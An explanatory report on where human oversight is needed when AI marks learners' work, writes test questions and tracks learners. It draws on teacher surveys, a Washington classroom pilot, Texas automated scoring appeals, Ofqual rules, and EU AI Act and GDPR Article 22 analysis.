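# Where human oversight is required when AI grades, edits and tracks learners

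## How AI is used to grade, edit and track, and who answers for it

Schools, universities, exam boards and publishers use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark learners' work, to write and select what learners read and answer, and to track their progress. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces machine scoring back to the test-scoring machines that IBM introduced in the 1940s. Later systems scored short essays after learning from scripts that people had already marked. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes how a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can use a mark scheme to mark an unseen answer without any training on marked scripts. Teachers can now use a chatbot for automated marking that used to require a testing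 company.

Much depends on what the assessment is for. Summative assessment leads to or counts towards a grade, a qualification or a decision on whether a learner progresses. Formative assessment is only meant to help a learner improve and does not affect a grade. The same software can do both. In Tian and colleagues' classroom pilot, a teacher made an assessment formative by letting students read the AI's comments and resubmit, and summative by allowing only one submission.

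An AI tool usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the AI system, or has another firm develop it, and sells or supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the school, university, exam board or publisher that uses the system in its own work. European law gives both of them duties when it classes a use as high-risk. The deployer's position can be unclear, though. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, which draws on the survey company Teacher Tapp's daily polls in England, reports that most teachers rely on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. A school may therefore be a deployer without having bought or chosen an AI tool.

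Human oversight means all the arrangements by which people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. Human review is one of those arrangements, in which a person examines an individual output before or after it takes effect. A university that tests its marking software every term and can switch it off has oversight, even if nobody has reviewed the mark on a particular essay.

### How common these uses are

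Most teachers in England and the United States now use AI. The US share rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). In England, the National Education Union's *State of education* survey found that 76% of the union's teacher members in state schools used it in February 2026, up from 53% a year earlier. Use was lower in the European Union when the OECD last surveyed teachers, in 2024, and it varied widely between countries. The EU average was 32%, compared with 14% of teachers in France (Yanatma, 2025, *How are teachers in Europe using AI in the classroom*).

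Marking is a small part of how teachers use AI. Surveys that cover marking include Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) for the US and a YouGov poll of UK teachers for the education trade show Bett, reported in Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*.

| Survey | Teachers asked | Use AI at all | Use it to mark or grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Education Union | 9,408 in England, February 2026 | 76% | 7% of all teachers |
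| YouGov, in Kenney | 1,033 in the UK, June 2026 | about 80% | 8% of those who use AI |
| OECD, in Yanatma | Lower secondary, EU, 2024 | 32% | 26% of those who use AI |
| Gallup | Over 2,000 in the US, April 2025 | 60% | 16% of all teachers, at least monthly |

The figures in the last column are closer than they look, because two of the surveys count only teachers who use AI. As a share of all teachers, the YouGov figure is 6 or 7% and the EU figure is roughly 8%, close to the union's 7%. American teachers seem to be about twice as likely to grade with AI. Wespieser reports that 46% of AI users in England use it for marking, which does not fit the other results. But the same article concludes that most use is for tasks other than marking, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

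Far more teachers use AI to write questions than to mark work. A quarter of US teachers told Gallup that they use AI at least monthly to make assessments. In Wespieser's data, half of the teachers who use AI create quizzes with it and 45% create test materials. Tracking is closer to marking in how common it is. In the US, 12% of teachers analyse student data with AI at least monthly, and 29% of AI-using teachers in the EU have used it to review data on participation or performance. All these figures are self-reported, and the OECD question does not distinguish between a teacher who tried a tool once and one who uses it every week.

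There is less evidence on how exam boards and publishers use AI. England has 248 awarding organisations, which set and certify qualifications and, by Ofqual's count, issue 11.8 million certificates a year. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that examiners recruited and paid by the boards mark all written papers for GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18. The boards use AI for other work. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* mentions assessment design, quality assurance and support for examiners, but doesn't give the number of organisations using AI for any of these. There is little data on publishers' use, though a survey by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, gives a hint. TPT polled 11,500 educators for its 2026 report, and their most common use of AI was creating resources, according to THE Journal's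 *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). Some of that material presumably reaches other teachers' classrooms without an editor reviewing it.

### An essay, a test question and a risk flag

The pilot by Tian and colleagues, with 19 teachers in Washington State, followed what is probably the usual sequence for grading an essay with AI. The teacher sets the task, and the AI can draft a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of each level of performance. The teacher edits this rubric or writes her own. The AI applies the rubric to the student's essay and produces a score and written comments. The teacher reads both, changes what she thinks is wrong and returns her own grade.

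The teacher's final step mattered in the pilot. In more than three quarters of the classrooms, the AI scored over 80% of the submitted work, and teachers found problems with the scores. The tool marked some students out of 20 on an assignment that the teacher had set out of 10. Another teacher saw it deduct points for things that were not in the rubric. Without the teacher's step, those scores would have gone out as grades and the AI would have been a sole marker, meaning a system whose mark becomes the learner's mark without a human judging the work. The same thing happens, with no change to the software, when a tired teacher accepts thirty scores without reading them.

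To produce a test question, an editor gives the AI a topic, a level and a format. The AI returns a question, the correct answer, some wrong options if the format is multiple choice, and perhaps a mark scheme. The editor checks that the answer is right, that no other option is defensible, that the syllabus covers the point and that the wording will not confuse learners for reasons unrelated to the subject. Some publishers try the question on a sample of learners before they release it. Exam boards often cannot, and Williamson notes that they rarely pre-test or re-use the questions in curriculum-based exam papers. The editor's check may then be the last one before learners sit the exam. A wrong answer key also affects more learners than a wrong essay score, because it harms everyone who answered correctly.

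The third case is learner tracking, the continuous collection and analysis of data on a learner's activity, attainment or risk of failing. The system gathers log-ins, attendance, late work and marks, compares them with those of earlier learners and estimates how likely the learner is to fail or leave. If the estimate passes a threshold, a risk flag appears beside the learner's name on a dashboard. A tutor weighs the flag against what she already knows about the learner, such as an illness, a new job or a broken laptop, and decides whether to call, offer help or do nothing.

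*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard from the same Washington pilot that made no predictions. It grouped students' most common questions and misconceptions, and teachers used it to plan what to teach again. When a system does make predictions, someone at the provider or the deployer chooses the threshold for flagging a learner long before a tutor reviews any flags. A struggling learner who falls just below that threshold gets no flag, so the tutor has nothing to review.

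### Approving, watching and hearing appeals

People can oversee such a workflow in three ways. In the first, a person approves each output before it counts, as the Washington teachers did with grades. In the second, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it, usually by checking a sample of the results or looking for strange patterns in them, and can step in. In the third, a person reviews an output only when somebody appeals. Testing specialists make finer distinctions. Williamson cites international guidelines with five ways to combine human and automated marking, from fully automated with no review to fully human.

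Having a person approve every output is the most thorough arrangement in principle, but Williamson observes that it saves the exam board no effort. Monitoring the system takes less effort but raises two questions that Williamson leaves open. If a checker finds a plainly wrong mark in the sample and nobody can explain why the system gave it, does the board have to re-mark every script? And does it count as human review when statisticians monitor the overall pattern of scores without reading any answers? Under the definitions above, that monitoring is oversight but not review.

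Texas combines human review with appeals. Since December 2023, the state's education agency has used an automated engine to score open-ended answers in its school tests, known as STAAR, while people review a quarter of the scores. The agency distinguishes the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one response to the next. School districts can ask for a rescore, and people do all the rescoring. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the agency's argument that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. The agency also says that its model "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring", but this description is generous because the engine does most of the first scoring.

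The Texas figures show how much an appeals route depends on who uses it. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about one for every five requests. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the growth to districts learning that they could ask. If she is right, a fair number of learners in the earlier years probably kept scores that a second reader would have raised. People, rather than the engine, had given 42% of the scores that the state later raised.

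### Who can correct an error and who bears it

| Party | What it can correct | What an error costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Nothing directly; can query or appeal | A grade, a place or help that was due |
| Teacher or editor | The single mark, question or flag | Time, and the trust of learners or readers |
| Institution (deployer) | The result on record, and whether and how it uses the system | Re-marking, complaints, sometimes its own standing |
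| Vendor (provider) | The system itself, for every customer | Contracts and reputation |
| Regulator | The rules, rarely an individual result | Public confidence in grades |

Learners have the most to lose when something goes wrong and the least power to correct it. Ofqual (2024) notes that qualification results can significantly affect the opportunities people go on to pursue. Learners do notice when something looks wrong. In the Washington pilot, students asked their English teacher whether a grade was accurate because the AI had given warm comments but a low score. Those students could ask a teacher, whereas a candidate in a large public exam usually has to submit a form by a deadline.

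Scoring errors also affect institutions. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that 11 Texas districts and campuses were due to see their official A–F ratings rise after the 2026 rescoring. Districts therefore have their own reason to appeal, and doing so also helps their students. A learner whose score doesn't affect anyone else's rating may have nobody with a similar reason to appeal on their behalf.

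The power to correct errors is also split. A teacher can change one essay's mark, but only the provider can fix the fault that produced it, and the provider may never hear of it unless the school reports it. Many schools have decided little about AI use, including who should report these faults. About half of the teachers in both British surveys said their school had no AI policy. Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58% of US teachers get no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Teachers are closest to the errors, but they often have to work out for themselves how to handle them.

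### Why have a person there at all

People who argue for human oversight usually give two reasons, and Ofqual's position on marking contains both. In September 2023 it told awarding organisations that using AI as a sole marker breaks its rules, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* includes Ofqual's later notice that its approach remains the same. One reason is that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how a system awards marks could make results unfair, and a person might catch its errors.

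Somebody also has to answer for the result. Ofqual's rules call for human judgement in marking decisions. In *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications quotes their definition of an assessor: "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Williamson likewise says it is essential to make clear who is accountable for the final mark.

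The argument from error depends on evidence about accuracy. It would be much weaker if a system marked more accurately than examiners do, and Ofqual says it would need further evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker. The argument from accountability would hold even if the system made no errors, because a learner who has failed can still reasonably want someone to explain the mark and to have the power to change it. Catching errors takes an experienced marker with time to read the work, but the person who answers for the result needs authority over it and, in a large exam board, may never see a script.

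## When European law treats an education system as high-risk

The European Union makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes as high-risk. A system doesn't need a record of errors to end up in that class. What matters is whether its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include employment, policing and education, and whether an exemption applies. Point 3 of the annex covers education and vocational training. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current wording, which lists AI systems for four uses:

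- (a) deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a person's learning
- (c) assessing what level of education a person will receive or can reach
- (d) monitoring students during tests to detect prohibited behaviour

Marking falls under point 3(b). The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives exam scoring as its example of a high-risk use in education. Placement under point 3(c) and exam monitoring under point 3(d) relate more to tracking learners.

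The rules apply well beyond schools and universities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain the most detailed official interpretation of the list so far. Under the draft, point 3 covers public and private institutions, from nurseries to adult education, whether they teach online or in person. It does not cover software for training teachers, though that may come under the employment part of the annex. Member states keep control of their own education systems, but they cannot each classify the same marking system differently.

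High-risk status subjects a system to requirements on matters such as accuracy and risk, rather than banning it, and Article 14 of the AI Act adds human oversight. The Act's oversight duty does not apply to systems that are not high-risk, though a school may have good reasons to check their output, and another law may require it to.

### The provider's stated purpose decides

The provider classifies the system before it reaches the market. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. The evidence for that purpose is what the provider has written in the instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. If the provider advertises the system on its sales page for grading end-of-year exams, the system has a high-risk purpose, even if every customer so far has used it only for homework.

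This test is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which are what most teachers in England use, according to Wespieser. If European teachers do the same, the law's treatment of these chatbots matters a great deal. The European Commission would look at how the provider presents the product. If the provider describes the chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, then the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning grading in the terms of service won't help a provider whose own examples show teachers grading. Taken literally, this one paragraph of a draft would make many popular chatbots high-risk systems, so providers have every reason to contest it.

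A school can also take on a provider's duties, because Article 25(1) imposes them on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a chatbot's maker has clearly ruled out grading, but a university writes a marking prompt and tells its staff to grade final essays with the chatbot, the university would seem to fit that description. A single teacher who grades this way without telling anyone is a harder case. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

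### The duties start in December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The regulation became applicable on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *EU AI Act News* (2026). Sources differ on when the legislators adopted it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May, whereas EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

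One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, so providers would rely on the standards to know what to build. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, as the European Parliament notes, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

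High-risk systems already on the market before the start date may escape the duties for longer, because the Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Mayer Brown reads the amended law as moving this cut-off along with the new dates. A marking tool launched in November 2027 could then stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Whether replacing the language model inside such a tool counts as a significant change will matter a great deal, since providers now do this several times a year. Systems meant for public authorities, which presumably include many state schools and universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign, according to the European Commission. Mayer Brown finds it unclear whether the Omnibus changes the timing for these systems.

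The guidelines are late as well. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish them, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The consultation was extended by four weeks and closed on 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a small newsletter, gives the end of 2026 as the target for final adoption. In early December 2026, the draft still appears to be the latest version. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a news round-up from late November, mentions no final guidelines on classification, though it covers a new draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must also carry out from 2 December 2027. The Commission's interpretations and worked examples below could therefore still change.

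### "A teacher makes the final decision"

Many people assume that a system is not high-risk if a teacher makes the final decision. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. The teacher makes the final decision on every grade.
2. Because she does, the system does not materially influence the outcome.
3. A system that does not materially influence the outcome is not high-risk.

The claim that a teacher decides may be true in a particular school, but the provider cannot promise it, because it must classify the product before sale, when it cannot know whether teachers will read every script. The provider can tell schools in the instructions that a teacher must decide. That describes how it wants people to work, but the system's purpose can still be to evaluate learning outcomes.

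Even if a teacher reads every script, the system can still influence her. Under Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system has no material influence if it has no impact on the substance of a decision, and so none on its outcome. A proposed mark of 14 out of 20 directly concerns the substance, so showing it to the teacher before she settles on her own mark will usually count as material influence. The European Commission goes further and writes that a system which produces a specific recommendation or evaluation plays "a decisive role". That seems too strong, because a recommendation that teachers overturn half the time hardly decides anything, but the Act requires only that the influence be material.

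Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The next sentence ties this exemption to four conditions. The Commission treats them as a closed list, so a provider has to meet one of them and cannot argue separately that its system is harmless. There is some room to disagree, since under the wording the exemption applies where a condition is met but isn't expressly ruled out elsewhere. The Commission's reading is probably the better one, because Article 6(6) lets it add new conditions when there is reliable evidence for them. That power would have little point if providers could already make up their own.

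Under paragraph 70 of the draft, classification under Annex III depends only on whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. The text of the annex supports this. Point 3(a) covers systems that "determine" admission, but point 3(b) uses the verb "evaluate", and a system can evaluate an essay without making the final decision about it. Human oversight is also one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so if having a person in charge removed that status, a provider could escape the duty by complying with it.

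When the Commission adds uses to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to consider, among other things, how far a human can override a decision or recommendation that may cause harm. The Act does not require providers to weigh this again for each product.

Under paragraph 71, a provider can still use human involvement as evidence that the system's own task is minor, for example because it only does preparatory work or polishes work that a person has finished. If a teacher marks an essay and the system then corrects the grammar of her comments, the fact that she marked first helps to show that the system did not evaluate anything. If the system marks first and she approves the mark, her approval does not help to show this. The Commission adds that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by writing a requirement for human involvement into the product.

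The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably follow the guidelines anyway, as EU AI Regulation Decoded predicts. But even a judge who ignored paragraphs 70 and 71 would still have to consider the verb in point 3(b), the four conditions and the test of material influence. Under any of these, the teacher's final say does not seem to be enough to keep a system that proposes marks out of the high-risk category.

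An AI second marker is harder to classify. The teacher marks every script without seeing the AI's mark, and the system then shows its mark wherever the two differ by more than a few points. A human has judged all the work, and the AI has no effect on most scripts. But if the teacher changes her mark after seeing the AI's, the system has influenced that grade, as it was probably meant to. The case for not treating the system as high-risk would be stronger if it only flagged scripts for her to recheck, without showing its marks, because the Commission accepts tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished human work.

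### The four exemptions

A system needs to meet only one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3). The Commission wants all four read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), another law firm's briefing, warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect. Providers assess their own systems, but they must document the assessment and register the system. Regulators can reopen the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules.

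The exemption for a narrow procedural task covers systems that change the form or arrangement of information without making a value judgement about it. Recital 53 gives as examples turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and finding duplicates. In a university, this could mean sorting applications by the level of course chosen. In the European Commission's view, a tool that labels documents as more or less useful, or gives them a score or rank, does more than a procedural task, which is enough to exclude any tool that scores answers.

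A system can also qualify for the exemption by improving the result of a completed human activity. The human work must already have a result, which the system may refine but not replace. The Commission points out that the legislators chose the word "improve" instead of "review". The exemption doesn't apply if the system offers a substantially different answer or changes the legal or economic position of the person concerned, so a system that changed a teacher's mark from 11 to 14 would not qualify. Rewording a teacher's feedback so that a 12-year-old can follow it should qualify, provided the judgement stays the same, and checking an exam paper for ambiguous wording can qualify too.

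The exemption for detecting patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, allows a system to do more. It may compare a completed human assessment with earlier ones and prompt someone to reconsider it, but it may not work out criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment. It also may not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review. For the Commission, this means that a person meaningfully and comprehensively examines what the first assessor considered, along with the system's result. The system should therefore explain any discrepancy it flags.

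Preparatory tasks are exempt if they come before the assessment and have little effect on it. Standard examples are indexing, searching, translating and linking files. Unlike a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task can't take place during the assessment. A tool that finds the relevant syllabus page for an examiner can count as preparatory because it gives her general information. A tool that reads the candidate's answer and suggests how many syllabus points it covers has begun to evaluate the answer, so the Commission would not consider it preparatory, even though the examiner has yet to award a mark.

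### Profiling and linked components

A system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise be exempt. This rule comes from Article 6(3) itself and does not depend on the guidelines. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of somebody, such as performance, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age doesn't necessarily count, because it involves no prediction or judgement.

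In education, the rule could mean that the exemptions rarely apply. The European Commission observes that systems in point 3 will often process personal data to analyse or predict a learner's academic path, and that this will often be profiling. A tool that groups students by predicted ability before an examiner sees their work would be high-risk if its purpose falls within point 3, even if it seems merely preparatory, because predicting ability is profiling.

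Profiling does not, however, make a system high-risk if its purpose is not listed in Annex III, because the rule only removes exemptions for systems that are listed there. A practice app can build a detailed profile of a learner's weaknesses without being high-risk, as long as it is not intended to evaluate learning outcomes in the sense of point 3(b). Data protection law still applies to the profile.

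Under the rule on linked components, splitting a system into parts also does not by itself avoid the high-risk classification. Consider a marking product with three parts: one turns handwriting into text, another scores each answer against the mark scheme, and the last adds up the scores. On their own, the transcriber and the adder could probably claim an exemption as procedural tools. Combined with the scorer, they produce a grade, and the Commission would treat the whole product as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that divide the work. A component can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case. A transcriber that only gives a human examiner a readable script should therefore keep its exemption.

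Article 6 contains no such rule. The Commission infers it from the need to stop providers from splitting a system to avoid the law, so it is easier to challenge than the rule on profiling. The definition of intended purpose gives it some support, since a company that sells the three parts together as a marking product has already stated their purpose.

### Five systems under point 3(b)

The draft works through a number of examples for point 3(b). The last column below applies the Commission's reasoning to changes in each system.

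| System | Status in the draft | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes marks on quizzes that count towards a final grade | High-risk | The provider limits it to quizzes that do not count |
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports inform grades | High-risk | The reports have no part in grading |
| Average-grade calculator | Exempt as a narrow procedural task | It judges work or predicts a missing mark |
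| Tool that spots odd patterns in a teacher's grading | Exempt as detecting patterns | It proposes new grades or rates the teacher |
| Language app that learners use by choice | Outside point 3(b) | It leads to an officially recognised certificate |

The clearest case is the quiz marker, which analyses students' answers and proposes grades. The European Commission counts it as high-risk even though someone else decides the final grade. The grades it proposes can be intermediate ones, if they later count in the final evaluation or affect the student's academic standing. The AI tool in the Washington pilot, which scored assignments for teachers to check, would probably also be high-risk if a company sold it in Europe for graded work.

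The learning assistant is mostly formative. It follows a student's progress, points out weaknesses and recommends what to practise. But it also writes a report with grades at the end of each unit, and the teacher uses these reports when she decides the student's grade for the term. That use makes the assistant high-risk. The example leaves a gap, though, because the intended purpose depends on the provider, while the classification here depends on what the teacher does. If the provider designed the reports for grading, the classification is straightforward. If it clearly and consistently described them as feedback only, and a teacher uses them for grades anyway, the provider can argue that she went outside the intended purpose. That argument would be weaker if the report printed a percentage next to a button for exporting it to the gradebook.

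An average-grade calculator is exempt even though it has more effect on the final result than either of these. It computes a weighted average of a student's existing grades, which the teacher then uses in her final evaluation. The Commission treats this as procedural because the calculation involves no judgement about the student's work. The calculator probably doesn't need an exemption, however. Under Article 3(1) of the Act, an AI system has to infer from its input how to generate an output, and a fixed formula in a spreadsheet does not obviously do that. If it isn't an AI system, the Act's high-risk rules don't apply and the provider has nothing to register. The analysis would be different for a calculator that estimated the mark of a student who had missed a test, because it would be predicting performance.

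The tool for checking a teacher's grading comes from Recital 53, so this exemption has firmer support than the draft alone would give it. In the Commission's version, a teacher who has usually given high grades for an assignment gives low grades to a group of students who did it in the same way. The system flags the change, and a human assessor looks into it and may adjust the grades. The tool could still lose the exemption if it counts as profiling the teacher. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission describes a system that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics, and finds that this is profiling and cancels the exemption. The grading tool is similar in that it also compares a named employee's decisions over time.

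The difference seems to be whether the system evaluates the grades, for example by flagging twelve as out of line, or the teacher, for example by describing her as unusually harsh. The Commission's example of a permitted tool in public administration supports this reading, since that tool does not evaluate staff performance for purposes such as the annual appraisal. If a head teacher wanted the reports for appraisals, the system producing them would probably be high-risk. This use would also come close to point 4 of Annex III, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates people at work.

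The language app falls outside point 3(b) because learners choose to use it to correct their mistakes, no institution requires it, and it leads to no formal credential. Its provider therefore doesn't have to document or register an exemption, unlike the maker of the grading checker. If public authorities recognised a certificate from the app, it would come within point 3(b) unless an exemption applied. If a school made the app compulsory, part of the Commission's reasoning would no longer apply, but the app could still fall outside point 3(b) as a formative tool if nobody used its scores for grades.

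### Where formative becomes summative

All these results depend on the European Commission's view that point 3(b) covers only summative assessment. The Act's wording does not make this obvious, because the point covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor steers the learning process when it gives more fraction problems to a student who can't add fractions. The Commission nevertheless places adaptive learning systems, intelligent tutors and learning analytics platforms outside the high-risk class, because they generally support learning and do not make final decisions about a person's education.

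The Commission bases its reading on the phrase "evaluate learning outcomes", which is weak support. It defines the phrase as appraising knowledge and skills against relevant standards, which a practice quiz does as much as a final exam, and it lists recommending remedial modules among the uses of such an evaluation. The best defence of its position is probably that steering counts only when it follows from a summative result, as when a failed end-of-year exam puts a student on a different track. The draft suggests this when it describes how summative evaluation can affect a learner's path. A court could accept that reading, which would keep the high-risk class to a manageable size. It could also decide that the legislators mentioned steering because they meant to include it, which would make many tutoring products high-risk.

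The Commission's definition of summative assessment is loose in another way. It includes assessment that leads to a grade, an evaluation or a qualification, and also assessment at the end of a formal unit such as a term. Read literally, it could cover an end-of-term quiz that doesn't count towards any result. But the Commission says more specifically that point 3(b) requires an evaluation towards a final decision affecting someone's educational or professional path, which suggests that the point doesn't cover such a quiz.

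The purpose of an assessment can also change after the learner has finished it. A teacher sets weekly practice quizzes in September and lets an AI system mark them. Nobody checks the marks because they do not count towards a grade. In May a student falls ill and misses the final exam, and the school decides to base her grade on the quizzes. A provider whose documents all excluded graded work would have a reasonable defence. The software is the same, but the school has changed its purpose, perhaps without realising it, and Article 25(1) could make the school answerable as a provider for the unchecked marks.

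## When a decision counts as automated

Data protection law also protects the student with the unchecked quiz marks, depending on how the school reached its decision about her. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes without human involvement. Schools have had to follow it since May 2018, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties start in December 2027.

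This test and the AI Act's can lead to different results. If an examiner reads every script and decides each mark herself, her marks are not automated decisions, even though the system that proposes them is probably high-risk under the Act. A decision can also count as automated when the system is not high-risk, because Article 22 has no list of uses and doesn't require the system to be AI. The leading case on Article 22 concerned a statistical credit score.

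### The three elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", which can include profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) divided this into three conditions, all of which must hold.

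The first requirement is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court reads it broadly enough to include a calculated score. A mark on an essay easily qualifies. A risk flag might also qualify if it directly affects the learner, such as by causing them to lose a place on a course.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, human involvement takes a decision outside the rule only if it is meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A teacher who approves thirty grades without opening the essays has therefore not taken those grades outside Article 22.

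The last condition concerns the effect on the person. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Failing a degree or losing a university place seems at least as serious. A practice quiz that doesn't count towards a grade would not normally have such an effect.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a school can break it even if no learner has objected. Regulators enforce it. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the Dutch regulator had found that Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The fine also covers Uber's failure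 to tell drivers enough about the process. Uber has appealed.

### Exceptions, safeguards and a proposed reform

An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. None of these fits ordinary grading very well. A university that has always marked essays by hand would struggle to show that its contract with students makes automated marking necessary. Consent must be freely given, and a student who needs the grade to graduate may not be free to refuse. That leaves legislation, which must include suitable safeguards and which a school can't write for itself. Recital 71 adds that such a decision "should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation and don't create prohibitions of their own, but this one makes automated grading in schools harder to justify.

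An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. This intervention comes after the decision and differs from the human involvement that would have kept the decision outside Article 22. A university can't use students' ability to appeal to a lecturer as an argument that its grades were never automated. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face tighter limits.

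People must also receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Rijo, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied. An organisation that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. A school that buys a marking system without a right to such an explanation from the provider may be unable to give one to its students. The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, with different terms.

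In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider digital omnibus, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that delayed the high-risk duties. The proposal would have reworded the prohibition as a permission with conditions and let organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The second change would have removed the main objection to using the exception for grades. An early compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to have dropped both changes, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

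The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. If that position also leaves Article 22 unchanged, the Commission would need the European Parliament's support to restore the changes. Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the EU institutions were still working on the package in late November. Until they agree on a text, the 2016 wording applies.

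### SCHUFA and the suggested grade

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

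Many providers of marking software could say that they only prepare a decision that someone else makes. The CJEU rejected that argument from the credit agency SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that if the bank "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the agency could deny making the decision and the bank couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

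The Court considered how heavily the bank relied on the score, but did not examine whether an employee had opened OQ's file. By analogy, if a university's system proposes a mark for every essay and lecturers accept 97 of every 100, the proposed mark could count as the decision even though a lecturer approves it. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an analysis published by the legal news service Law360, predicted that the judgment would matter well beyond banking. But the Court was ruling on credit scores, so applying the judgment to grades is an inference.

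The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove much either. A lecturer who reads the essay, settles on 62 and then sees that the system also proposed 62 has not drawn on the proposal. If the system is accurate, careful lecturers will agree with it most of the time. A better sign is how lecturers respond when the proposed mark is wrong. The university can check this by having other markers grade a sample of the same essays without seeing the system's marks. If the lecturers accepted most of the wrong marks, the 97% acceptance rate looks much more like the banks' behaviour in SCHUFA.

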